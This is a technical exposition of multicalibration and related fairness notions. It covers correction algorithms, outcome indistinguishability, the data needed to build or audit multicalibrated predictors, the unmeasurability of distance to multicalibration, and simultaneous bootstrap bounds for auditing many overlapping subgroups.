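The bound on corrections doesn't depend on the number of subgroups, so it is the same for 5 billion subgroups as for ten, although finding the next violated subgroup may take far longer with 5 billion. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning on the same family, up to polynomial factors. If every subgroup has the same tolerance $\alpha$ and a mass of at least $\gamma$, a correction may lower the squared error by only about $\alpha^2\gamma$, so the bound rises to the order of $1/(\alpha^2\gamma)$.

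Multicalibration uses the same loop, except that the auditor checks slices of subgroups, formed by dividing scores into bins of width $\lambda$. The algorithm ignores slices that contain less than a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of their subgroup, so the smallest slice it corrects has a mass of about $\alpha\lambda\gamma$. Correcting an error of about $\alpha$ there lowers the squared error by about $\alpha^3\lambda\gamma$. If $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are all 0.1, the bounds on the number of corrections are on the order of 1,000 for multiaccuracy and 100,000 for multicalibration. Multicalibration also needs more data, because the slices change whenever the scores do and the auditor can't list every check in advance.

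Haghtalab and colleagues describe the loop as a game in which one player proposes a predictor and the other picks the subgroup and score range where that predictor does worst. They show that many published algorithms differ mainly in the two players' strategies.

### Correcting an existing model

Kim and colleagues' algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, starts from a finished model and needs only its outputs and a modest set of labelled cases. In each round, an auditor trains a simple learner, such as ridge regression or a small decision tree, to predict the model's errors. If the learner succeeds, the algorithm uses its predictions to correct the model's scores. The auditor also searches for errors separately among people with scores above and below one half, because false alarms and missed cases may have different causes.

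The corrected model passes only the tests that this learner can find. A ridge regression on gender and age would miss the same errors as the linear regression in the previous section, so the algorithm would leave the constant prediction of 0.4 uncorrected.

Kim and colleagues also prove a "do no harm" guarantee for the subgroups that the auditor checks. With a small enough $\alpha$, the yes/no classification error rate in such a subgroup can't exceed three times its original value plus $4\beta$, where $\beta$ is a margin chosen in advance. If the original error rate is 2% and $\beta$ is 0.01, the new rate could be as high as 10%, which is a weak guarantee, but they consider the bound very pessimistic and don't expect errors to rise at all.

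In theory, correcting a model sacrifices almost no accuracy, because every correction lowers the squared error. But with limited data, an auditor can mistake noise for a violation. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) report a trade-off between calibration and overall error, and recommend stopping early to control it. They also find in simulations that random forests, which combine many decision trees, often predict better overall than linear regression but can be more biased within subgroups. Linear regression has an advantage within subgroups because, if its inputs include an indicator for each subgroup, its errors on the training data average exactly zero in every one.

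### Conditions between the two notions

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, define a series of conditions that runs from multiaccuracy towards multicalibration. They multiply each error by a weight $w$ that depends on the score, and require

$$\big|\,E[g(x)\,w(f(x))\,(Y-f(x))]\,\big|\le\alpha$$

for every subgroup $g$ and every weight $w$ in a chosen set. With only the constant weight 1, this is multiaccuracy. With one weight for each bin, equal to 1 for scores inside the bin and 0 elsewhere, it is multicalibration. *Degree-$k$ multicalibration* uses the weights $1, f, f^2,\dots,f^{k-1}$.

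Degree 2 therefore adds a single condition per subgroup, that $E[g(x)f(x)(Y-f(x))]$ be close to zero. This is enough to catch the bank that gave scores of 0.1 and 0.9 to people with repayment rates of 0.3 and 0.7. Within that subgroup, the average is

$$\tfrac12(0.1)(0.3-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9)(0.7-0.9)=-0.08.$$

Gopalan and colleagues prove that when the degree-2 conditions hold exactly, the scores in a subgroup can't vary more than the true probabilities. The bank's scores have a variance of 0.16 and the true probabilities 0.04, so the model exaggerates the differences between people. The degree-2 conditions rule out this kind of overconfidence but don't guarantee that each score is right. Suppose equal numbers of people receive scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their true rates are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.85. These scores satisfy both conditions because the errors cancel, although the middle score is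 0.10 too high.

Low-degree multicalibration is designed to provide some of the benefits of multicalibration more efficiently. The gain is largest when a model predicts one of many classes, because full multicalibration sorts the whole list of class probabilities into bins, and the number of bin combinations grows exponentially with the number of classes.

Another intermediate notion, *calibrated multiaccuracy*, combines multiaccuracy with calibration over the whole population. Casacuberta, Gopalan and Kanade (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, find that multiaccuracy alone is a weak tool for building learning algorithms, but adding overall calibration recovers several results that previously required multicalibration. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) therefore treats it as a useful relaxation of multicalibration.

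Multiaccuracy is less useful as a guarantee to members of a subgroup. Suppose a population consists of two equally large subgroups, and in each, half the members receive a score of 0.3 and half receive 0.7. The true rates for these halves are 0.4 and 0.6 in one subgroup, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other. The average score in each subgroup matches its true average of 0.5, and each score matches the true rate among everyone in the population who receives it. But within each subgroup, every score is off by 0.1.

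### Outcome indistinguishability

A patient either survives five years or doesn't, so nobody can observe the frequency behind a prediction of 70% for that one patient. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, give such predictions a meaning by asking whether anyone could tell the model's version of the world from the real one. Take a patient with attributes $x$ and a real outcome $Y$, and let $\tilde Y$ be a simulated outcome that equals 1 with probability $f(x)$. A predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of tests if every test $A$ in the class satisfies

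$$\big|\Pr[A(x,Y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde Y)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that receives patient files with either real or simulated outcomes and tries to tell which kind it has. They define four levels by what else the board may use:

- nothing beyond the files and outcomes
- the model's score for each patient in the files
- the model's answers to queries about any other patient, real or invented
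- the model's code

A board that sees only files and outcomes can detect exactly the errors that multiaccuracy forbids. In the example with four cells, suppose the board checks whether each applicant is a man under 40 who repaid. This is true of 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% of real records and 0.25 × 0.4 = 10% of simulated ones, and the difference of 0.05 is the weighted error of that cell. If the board also sees the scores, it can detect the errors that multicalibration forbids. In the bank's subgroup with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, real and simulated repayments look alike without the scores. With them, the board can see that 35% of real records and 45% of simulated ones are of people who scored 0.9 and repaid.

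Auditors who can query the model or read its code can run tests that go beyond multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues show that queries add power only if auditors can choose them after seeing the case. They also prove that, for some populations, no efficient predictor can pass every fast test that uses queries, assuming a well-studied counting problem is as hard as it seems. They conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in courts, should be able to query the model and not just receive its past predictions. The proof shows that past predictions can be insufficient, but it relies on a specially constructed population, so it doesn't show how much ordinary audits lose without queries.

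A predictor can pass such tests even when its probabilities are wrong. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell them apart in advance. Predicting 0.5 for everyone then passes every feasible test that uses only files, outcomes and scores.

### What accurate predictions leave open

Neither notion requires a model to treat subgroups alike. Suppose the bank corrects its model so that the scores in the four cells are 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and then lends to everyone with a score above 0.5. It accepts all women under 40 and all men aged 40 and over, and rejects everyone else. This is the same pattern as the gerrymandered classifier of Kearns and colleagues, with age in place of race. The model is perfectly multicalibrated, but an audit of acceptance rates would still find four certificates.

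Subgroups outside the family get no protection either. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a disadvantaged group in which half the members are certain to repay a loan and half are certain not to. A score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated for the group, and the model must score the reliable half accurately only if the family contains that half. If the bank records nothing about applicants except group membership, no family can contain it.

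The definitions also take the recorded outcome as given. If managers have rated older employees unfairly, a model that accurately predicts those ratings is multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call unfair data the most important problem that multicalibration leaves unaddressed. They add that even an accurately recorded outcome can reflect past injustice, for example when a group earns less because of historical discrimination.

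Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend accuracy within groups as a standard of fairness with an example about weather forecasts. Over ten winter days, a forecaster gives a daily 80% chance of rain in city A and 20% in city B, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts match the rate of rain in each city, but the mayor of A can complain that A's dry days had a forecast of 80% and B's only 20%. This difference violates *balance*, a rule that requires equal average scores for people with the same outcome. The unequal errors aren't a sign of bias, because nobody could have distinguished A's dry days from its wet ones beforehand. The forecaster could satisfy balance by predicting 50% in both cities, but would then be off by 30 points in each. Calibration and balance can hold together only in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal rates of the event in both groups.

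Their medical example is Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi clients to equalise false positive rates would mislead the people who most need the information. A company shouldn't give every Ashkenazi client the same score either, and multicalibration on a rich enough family of subgroups would make it look for differences within each population. Requiring equal error rates also lets a company comply by making more mistakes about the group it used to serve better.

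These arguments are most convincing when a prediction informs the person it describes. They are less convincing for loans and jobs, where an accurate score can pass on a disadvantage the applicant did nothing to deserve. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that equalizing error rates may be a deliberate way to correct for this, and suggest studying how to apply that correction to a predictor that is already multicalibrated. A bank would then start from accurate estimates for each subgroup and decide openly how far its lending should depart from them.

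## How much data the guarantees require

The previous section mostly treated averages over the whole population as known. In practice an auditor or developer has only a sample, and how large it must be depends on the task. Checking a finished model for disparities across millions of subgroups can take as few as 25,000 observations, though small subgroups require far more. Building a multicalibrated predictor generally takes more data than checking for disparities. Measuring how far a model is from the nearest multicalibrated predictor can be impossible with any amount of data.

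### Checking a finished model

Take a single subgroup $g$ and $n$ randomly chosen users. For each user, the auditor computes $g(x)(Y-b)$, whose population average is the signed mass-weighted disparity. This number always lies between $-b$ and $1-b$, a range of width 1. For independent values in such a range, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one:

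$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{sample average}-\text{true average}|>\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

An auditor who estimates $|G|$ disparities from the same data has $|G|$ chances of a bad estimate. By the union bound, the probability of at least one is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, $2|G|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This holds however much the subgroups overlap. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$, the risk the auditor will accept, and solving for $n$ gives

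$$n=\frac{\ln(2|G|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Ten attributes with four values each define 9,765,625 subgroups. By the formula, a sample of about 24,700 users is enough for the auditor to be 95% confident that the mass-weighted error is at most 0.02 for every subgroup.

A single subgroup would need about 4,600 users, and the 5.8 billion subgroups in the census test by Němeček and colleagues would need about 32,700. The required sample grows only logarithmically with the number of subgroups, but it grows faster with precision, since halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it.

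The formula treats the overall rate $b$ as known. If the auditor estimates it from the same 24,700 users, the estimate will be within 0.009 of the truth with 95% confidence, which adds an error of at most 0.009 times the subgroup's mass. With this method, checking multiaccuracy takes about four times as much data (98,900 users) because the prediction error $f(x)-Y$ can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

Kearns and colleagues make the same point about $d$ yes/no attributes: data in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$ are enough to estimate the rates of $2^d$ groups, so the obstacle is computation. They also cover infinite families, for which $\ln|G|$ is useless, by using the *VC dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of people that the family can split in every possible way, so that for each subset of them some subgroup contains exactly that subset. There are infinitely many halfspaces over $d$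 numerical attributes, but their VC dimension is only $d+1$. With $n$ observations, the largest error over the whole family is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(G)\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

so the auditor needs roughly $\mathrm{VC}(G)/\varepsilon^2$ observations, ignoring logarithms.

Kearns and colleagues' theorem adds a second VC dimension, for the class of models that the developer could have trained. This term matters if the developer chose the model using the data used to measure its fairness, because that choice may favour a model that looks fair only in that sample. An auditor who tests a finished model on new records can omit this term.

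### The cost of small subgroups

A sample of 24,700 users contains, on average, about 25 members of a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of the population. The guarantee still holds for this subgroup but gives the auditor no useful information, because the subgroup's mass-weighted disparity can't exceed 0.001 anyway.

Suppose the auditor wants the refusal rate in every subgroup to within 10 percentage points, again with 95% confidence over the whole family. Applying the formula to the members alone gives $\ln(2|G|/0.05)/(2\times0.1^2)$, or about 990 members. If the subgroup has 0.1% of users, finding 990 members takes about 990,000 random users. In general, for a subgroup of mass $m$,

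$$n\approx\frac{\ln(2|G|/\delta)}{2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

The required data grows by a factor of 3.3 when the number of subgroups increases from ten to ten million, and by a factor of 100 when the smallest subgroup shrinks from 10% of users to 0.1%.

An auditor who can recruit members of a subgroup directly, or write prompts for invented members, needs only 990 of them, whatever the subgroup's share of real users. But those 990 cover only one subgroup. If the auditor instead gives invented users random values of ten four-valued attributes, a subgroup defined by three attributes appears in one prompt in 64, so the auditor needs about 63,000 prompts to reach 990 for that subgroup. A subgroup defined by five attributes appears in one prompt in 1,024, which raises the total to about a million.

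Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic about small subgroups and rare behaviours, because it ignores the fact that $g(x)(Y-b)$ is zero for nearly everyone. Suppose a chatbot refuses 4% of requests overall and 9% in a subgroup with 2% of users, a mass-weighted disparity of 0.001. To estimate this to within 0.0005, with the same allowance for 9,765,625 subgroups, the formula above gives 39.6 million users. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, gives about 290,000. (Bootstrap bounds, which estimate the variation by resampling the data, are another way to avoid worst-case formulas.)

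Calibration is harder to check because the auditor has to divide each subgroup again by score. Suppose a model uses ten scores and gives one of them to a tenth of a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of users. That slice contains one user in 10,000. Estimating its error to within 10 points takes about 1,100 members, so the auditor would have to sample about 11 million users at random.

Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, prove that this dependence on size is unavoidable. They consider subgroups with a mass of at least $\gamma$ and scores that go to at least a fraction $\psi$ of the subgroup. For a finite class of models $H$, measured and true calibration errors agree to within $\varepsilon$ in every such slice, for every model at once, if the number of observations is on the order of

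$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\gamma\psi}\,\log\frac{|G|\,|H|}{\delta\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the width of the score bins. Their lower bound has the same factor $1/(\varepsilon^2\gamma\psi)$. The corresponding factor in the original analysis by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues was $1/(\varepsilon^3\gamma^{3/2}\psi^{3/2})$.

Statisticians call this kind of guarantee *uniform convergence*. It lets a developer optimise any objective over the class and still trust the measured calibration error of the resulting model. It doesn't show that the class contains a well-calibrated model, because every model in it could have a large error that is measured accurately.

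### Building a multicalibrated predictor

Recent work on building such predictors uses the version of the error, mentioned in the previous section, that is summed over all scores. A predictor $f$ has multicalibration error at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\max_{g\in G}\ \sum_v\Big|\,E\big[g(x)\,\mathbf 1\{f(x)=v\}\,(v-Y)\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{f(x)=v\}$ is 1 for people who receive the score $v$ and 0 for everyone else. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), by Collina and colleagues, translates earlier results into this measure. Leaving out logarithms, the progress looks like this:

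| Method | Observations needed | Effect of halving $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original correction algorithm (2017) | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ | 128 times the data |
| First conversions of online algorithms (2022) | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 16 times the data |
| Conversion of a faster online algorithm (2025) | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times the data |

An online algorithm goes through the records one at a time and predicts each outcome before seeing it. After $T$ records it has produced $T$ prediction rules. The final predictor picks one of these rules at random each time it computes a score.

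The exponent 3 comes from a trade-off in the number of scores, $K$. Rounding predictions to $K$ evenly spaced scores causes an error of about $1/K$. Using more scores reduces this error but leaves fewer records for each score. If $T$ records are spread evenly over the $K$ scores, chance shifts the sum of the outcomes at each score by about $\sqrt{T/K}$. Adding these shifts over all $K$ scores and dividing by $T$ gives an error of about $\sqrt{K/T}$. The two errors are equal when $K$ is about $T^{1/3}$, which makes each about $T^{-1/3}$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ records.

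Plain calibration needs less data. A developer can estimate the overall rate from about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ records and give everyone that score. Multicalibration also scales as $\varepsilon^{-2}$ if the number of groups stays fixed while $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The developer can divide people into cells, where everyone in a cell belongs to exactly the same groups, and estimate the average outcome in each. With $|G|$ groups there are at most $2^{|G|}$ cells, so this takes about $2^{|G|}/\varepsilon^2$ records. That is easy for three groups, which give at most eight cells, but the method works poorly for large families of groups. The 9,765,625 subgroups from ten attributes divide people into 1,048,576 cells, and estimating all the cell averages with a typical total error of 0.1 would take about 26 million records.

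### Why the exponent can't fall below three

Collina and colleagues prove that when the number of groups may grow, any method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. They construct a population in which a multicalibrated predictor could be used to recover a long list of hidden facts, and show that learning those facts requires that much data.

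The population has $m$ equally common types of people, with $m$ close to $1/\varepsilon$. The true probability of the event rises in steps from type to type. With 64 types, for example, the odd-numbered ones can have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 + 4/1,024, 0.25 + 8/1,024 and so on. Each even-numbered type has either the same probability as the type before it or one that is 1/1,024 higher. Each of these 32 choices is a hidden bit.

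A predictor that gave everyone the average would be calibrated overall, so the groups must be chosen to rule out predictors whose errors cancel. Suppose a predictor gives several types the same score, which is too high for some and too low for others. Because the true probabilities rise from type to type, the overestimated types all come before the underestimated ones, and a group containing only the early types would separate the two kinds of error. The family doesn't contain every such group, but weighted sums of the groups it does contain approximate all of them. On this population, the average distance between a predictor's scores and the true probabilities is therefore at most about $\log m$ times its multicalibration error.

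The next step is to recover the hidden bits. Collina and colleagues use only staircases that differ from one another in at least an eighth of their bits, which still leaves exponentially many. If a predictor's scores are close enough to the true probabilities on average, the true staircase is nearer to those scores than any other. A sufficiently multicalibrated predictor therefore determines every bit.

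Learning one bit requires distinguishing two probabilities that differ by roughly $1/m$, which takes on the order of $m^2$ observations of that type. There are $m/2$ bits, so the total is on the order of $m^3$, or $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The proof makes this precise with Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of many candidates from limited information.

The result is asymptotic, and its constants are no guide to practice. The family has only about $\log^4(1/\varepsilon)$ groups as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but for 16 types the formulas that define it produce about 248,000 groups, more than the 65,536 subsets that 16 types have. The theorem describes how the data requirement grows in the worst case, so a developer can't use it to work out how many records a particular model needs. A real population with a simpler pattern may need far fewer records than the worst case.

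### Predictions made in sequence

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower bound on error for forecasters who must predict each outcome as it arrives, without assuming that the outcomes come from a fixed population. Over $T$ rounds, the total multicalibration error must be at least on the order of $T^{2/3}$, or $T^{-1/3}$ per round on average. Existing algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm for plain calibration achieves an exponent slightly below 2/3, so multicalibration is strictly harder.

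In the simplest version of the proof, the forecaster even knows the true probability in each round. Reporting that probability leaves some random error at each of many scores, and the errors add up. The forecaster could try to cancel them by moving later forecasts away from the true probability. Three groups of rounds prevent this: those where the forecast is well above the true probability, well below it, or close to it. The altered forecasts fall into the first two groups, where they build up a bias.

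These groups depend on the forecast itself. A similar limit holds for a family of about $\log^3 T$ ordinary groups, which depend only on a person's attributes. This limit disappears if the number of ordinary groups is fixed, because the forecaster can then run a separate calibration algorithm in every cell.

### Fixed scores and richer predictions

The methods that first reached $\varepsilon^{-3}$ produce randomised predictors, so two identical loan applicants may get different scores. The best earlier method with fixed scores needed about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ observations. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, close this gap with a predictor that always gives the same person the same score and needs about

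$$\frac{1/\varepsilon+\log|G|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

observations. The number of groups now affects only the smaller $\varepsilon^{-2}$ term.

Drawing each person's score once and keeping it doesn't work when many people share the same attributes. Noarov and Roth give an example with two equally common types, one that never experiences the event and one that always does. A randomised predictor gives the first type a score of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second type. Exactly a third of the people who receive 1/3 experience the event, as do two thirds of those who receive 2/3. If the developer fixes one of these scores for each type, this mix of types is lost and the calibration error is at least 1/6, which is reached when both types get the same score.

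The solution is to restrict the random scores before fixing them. Types that occur often in the data may receive only scores close to their observed rate, while rare types may receive any score. Fixing any one type's score then changes little, because either few people have that type or its possible scores are close together.

Some models predict more than one number. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that wants to know a patient's expected length of stay (the mean), how much it might vary (the variance) and how lopsided that variation is (the skewness). Variance can't be multicalibrated alone. Suppose two types of patient are equally common, and one always stays one day while the other always stays two. The correct variance for each type is zero, but the patients with a predicted variance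 of zero, taken together, have a variance of 1/4. Predicting the mean as well separates the two types.

For $k$ such quantities, each defined in terms of the earlier ones, Lu and colleagues show that about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ observations are necessary and sufficient under certain regularity conditions. Mean, variance and skewness together therefore take $\varepsilon^{-5}$. The exponent grows because the number of possible combinations of predictions is about $\varepsilon^{-k}$. (Predicting one of many classes can be worse still, with data requirements that are exponential in the number of classes for some notions of calibration.)

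### The price of not listing the groups

The algorithms behind these bounds go through the groups one by one, which is impractical for billions of groups. A common alternative is to use an *ERM (empirical risk minimisation) oracle*, a subroutine that takes weighted records and returns the group that fits them best. The search methods for finding the worst-treated subgroup serve the same purpose, though they don't always find the best group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* gives an algorithm that uses an ERM oracle and needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ observations for a family of VC dimension $d$. Earlier methods of this kind needed at least $1/\varepsilon^7$ observations.

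A developer with unlimited computing power needs only about $\varepsilon^{-3}+d\varepsilon^{-2}$ observations. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 11,000 instead of 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper proves that the extra observations are unavoidable when $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$ and at most polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, and the developer can access the family only by calling the subroutine a reasonable number of times.

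These results are lower bounds on the data a developer needs to produce a multicalibrated predictor in the worst case, not on the data needed for auditing. An auditor checking only whether a finished model has a large mass-weighted disparity still needs only about $\log|G|/\varepsilon^2$ observations, because the model is fixed and the auditor doesn't have to learn anyone's true probability.

An auditor may also want to estimate a finished predictor's multicalibration error, which sums the absolute errors over all scores for each subgroup. This sum equals the largest total obtainable by giving each score's error a plus or minus sign. With $k$ scores there are $2^k$ choices of signs, so the union bound covers $2^k|G|$ averages instead of $|G|$. For 50 scores, 9,765,625 subgroups, 95% confidence and an error of 0.02, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 269,000 observations.

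Computing the estimate is simple if the subgroups are few enough to list. With only an ERM oracle, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* proves that approximating the error within a certain constant factor is NP-hard for some families. Apart from sampling error, fewer than $4k$ oracle calls are enough to estimate it within a factor of $\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of scores. For 50 scores, that factor is about seven. For some families, it is therefore computationally easier to build a new multicalibrated predictor than to measure the error of an existing one.

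### Why the distance to multicalibration can't be measured

A model with a small multicalibration error may still need large changes to its scores to become perfectly multicalibrated. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) study the *distance to multicalibration*, the smallest average change in scores that would make a model perfectly multicalibrated. They prove that in some cases no finite sample can show whether this distance is zero or above 0.3.

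The example has three equally common types of people and two overlapping groups, one containing types 1 and 2 and the other containing types 2 and 3. The model gives everyone a score of 0.5.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | $0.8+\alpha$ |
| Model's score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If $\alpha$ is exactly zero, the true average in both groups is 0.5. The model is perfectly multicalibrated and its distance is zero.

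Now let $\alpha$ be positive but tiny. A predictor that is calibrated in the first group must either give both types 0.5 or give each its true probability. In the second group, it must either give both types $0.5+\alpha/2$ or give each its true probability. Type 2 belongs to both groups and can have only one score, and the two common scores now differ, so the only multicalibrated predictor is the one that gives every type its true probability. The model is 0.3 away from this predictor for types 1 and 2 and $0.3+\alpha$ away for type 3, so its distance jumps from zero to slightly above 0.3.

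To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to know whether type 3's probability is exactly 0.8. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, the standard error of the estimated probability shrinks to the size of $\alpha$ after 160,000 observations of type 3. If $\alpha$ is 0.0001, this takes 16 million observations. For any sample size, some values of $\alpha$ are too small to detect.

Derhake and colleagues report the same problem for the distance to two weaker conditions, low-degree multicalibration and calibrated multiaccuracy. For plain multiaccuracy, they show how to compute the distance when the true average in each group is known exactly, but leave open whether an auditor can estimate it efficiently from data.

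Despite this result, an auditor can still check whether scores are badly biased in a listed group, because that doesn't require computing the distance. The model's weighted error in the second group is only $\alpha/3$, and an ordinary check would correctly find it close to zero in both cases. The distance jumps because it counts only *perfectly* multicalibrated predictors as acceptable, and a tiny change in the world can add or remove one of them. But the ordinary check doesn't measure how much a developer would have to change the scores, and it doesn't detect that every type's score is off by about 0.3.

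### Measures that can replace it

One alternative is to measure the distance to calibration in each group separately, multiply it by the group's mass and take the largest value. A small change in the true probabilities changes this number only slightly, so sampling error doesn't make it jump. However, the number doesn't reflect whether the corrections needed in different groups are compatible. In the example it equals $\alpha/3$, although the nearest predictor that is calibrated in both groups is more than 0.3 away.

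Derhake and colleagues propose smoothing the original distance instead. Their *continuised* distance is the largest original distance over all probabilities within a small radius of the true ones, in the limit as that radius shrinks to zero. In the example this gives 0.3 at $\alpha=0$, since the original distance is about 0.3 for every small positive $\alpha$.

They prove that, when the groups together cover everyone, this smoothed measure equals the distance to a predictor that is calibrated on every group and every intersection of groups. In the example, type 2 is the intersection of the two groups. Once the family includes this intersection, a score of 0.5 for people whose true probability is 0.2 counts as an error, and the model no longer passes by coincidence when $\alpha$ is zero. The measure is also the sum, over cells, of each cell's mass times its distance to calibration. If the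 true probabilities change by some amount on average, the measure changes by at most that amount.

The drawback is that there may be exponentially many cells. Derhake and colleagues describe a population with $k$ groups and $2^{k-1}$ equally common types, each in its own cell, and a model that predicts 0.5 for everyone. In one version, every type has a true probability of 0.5, so the distance is zero. In the other, half the types always experience the event and half never do, so the distance is 0.5. The two versions look almost identical unless the auditor sees the same type at least twice. With 40 groups, repeats become common only after several hundred thousand observations, and with 60 groups only after several hundred million.

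When there are few cells and none is very small, an auditor can use a sample of size polynomial in the number of cells to estimate the smoothed distance. However, this estimate bounds the true distance only loosely. With four cells and an estimate of 0.01, even an auditor with unlimited data would know only that the true distance lies between 0.01 and 0.8.

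## Statistical tests over many overlapping groups

The formulas in the previous section hold for any population, so they often overestimate how much data a particular audit needs. An auditor who already has a dataset can use statistical tests, which estimate the uncertainty from that data. But these tests must account for the number of subgroups the auditor examines.

### False alarms

A test at the 5% level wrongly flags about one in twenty subgroups that have no disparity. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 subgroups, of which 50 have a real disparity, and the test detects 80% of real disparities. On average, it will flag 40 of the 50 and 47.5 of the other 950, so more than half of the flags will be false.

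One of the two main ways statisticians limit false alarms is to control the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of making even one false flag. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below 5% by dividing 5% by the number of tests, so each of 1,000 subgroups is tested at the 0.005% level. The correction relies on the union bound, so it is valid for overlapping subgroups, but it is stricter than necessary when they share many members, because their sampling errors then tend to occur together.

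The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flags that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no flags. Auditors usually control it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses each subgroup's p-value, the probability of seeing a disparity at least as large as the observed one if the subgroup had none. Suppose ten subgroups have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.035, 0.07, 0.09, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the auditor accepts a rate of 10%. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on. The largest p-value below its threshold is 0.035, which is compared with 0.04, so the auditor flags that subgroup and the three with smaller p-values. Bonferroni at 10% would flag two subgroups, and uncorrected tests would flag six.

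The false discovery rate is the average share of false flags over many possible audits, and the share in any single audit can be much higher.

### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows how to bound the disparities of many overlapping subgroups at once. The auditor needs only an *audit trail*, a record of the model's predictions and the true outcomes on data held out from training. The auditor can measure disparity against the population average or any other target, such as another group's rate.

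The method uses the bootstrap to imitate sampling error. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Draw as many records as the audit trail contains, at random and with replacement.
2. For every subgroup, subtract its disparity in the original data from its disparity in the resampled data.
3. Write down the largest of these differences.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the largest differences stay below.

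Subtracting that value from every observed disparity would give lower bounds that all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. This works for overlapping subgroups because each resample changes their rates together.

This version fails when subgroups are small. In a subgroup of three people, resampling can easily change the refusal rate by 33 or 67 percentage points. If the family contains many such subgroups, one of them will nearly always have the largest difference. The bootstrap then no longer approximates the true sampling error, because estimates for tiny subgroups don't become more accurate as the dataset grows. Even if it did, the bound for a subgroup containing half the population would be as loose as the bound for a subgroup of three people.

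Cherian and Candès first stabilise the differences by multiplying each one by the subgroup's share of the original data and by its share of the resample, so tiny subgroups contribute almost nothing to the maximum. But the auditor has to divide by the square of the subgroup's share to recover ordinary disparities. The margin for a subgroup with 10% of the population is then 100 times the margin for the whole population, whereas ordinary sampling error would be only about three times as large.

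The second repair rescales the differences before taking the maximum. In its recommended form, the margin for a subgroup of mass $m$ is

$$t^*\sigma\,\frac{\max(m,p_*)^{3/2}}{m^2},$$

where $t^*$ comes from the rescaled bootstrap, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the behaviour in the whole sample and $p_*$ is a threshold that the auditor chooses. Above the threshold, the margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, as in ordinary sampling theory. Below it, halving a subgroup's size quadruples the margin. The choice of $p_*$ therefore affects which subgroups get useful bounds. The rescaling also makes the bounds for the largest subgroups somewhat looser.

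The guarantee becomes exact only as the sample grows. In one simulation, bounds meant to all hold at once 90% of the time did so in 81% of trials with 200 records and 88% with 1,600, so the bounds from a small audit may hold less often than stated.

Cherian and Candès demonstrate the method on simulated data, with a model that predicts a range for each case. The range should contain the true value 90% of the time, but may do so less often for some cases. The only attribute is a number from 0 to 5, and the subgroups are the 1,275 intervals whose endpoints are multiples of 0.1. From 4,000 observations, they conclude with 95% confidence that the ranges contain the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2. Because the 95% confidence applies to all the bounds at once, the auditor can look at the data before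 deciding which intervals to report.

Each resample requires finding the largest difference over the whole family. This is easy for 1,275 intervals, but for billions of subgroups it means solving the search problem again for each of several hundred resamples.

### Certifying and flagging

These bounds let an auditor *certify* that a model performs well enough in particular subgroups. An auditor may instead want to *flag* subgroups where the model performs badly. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they control the family-wise error rate for certificates and only the false discovery rate for flags.

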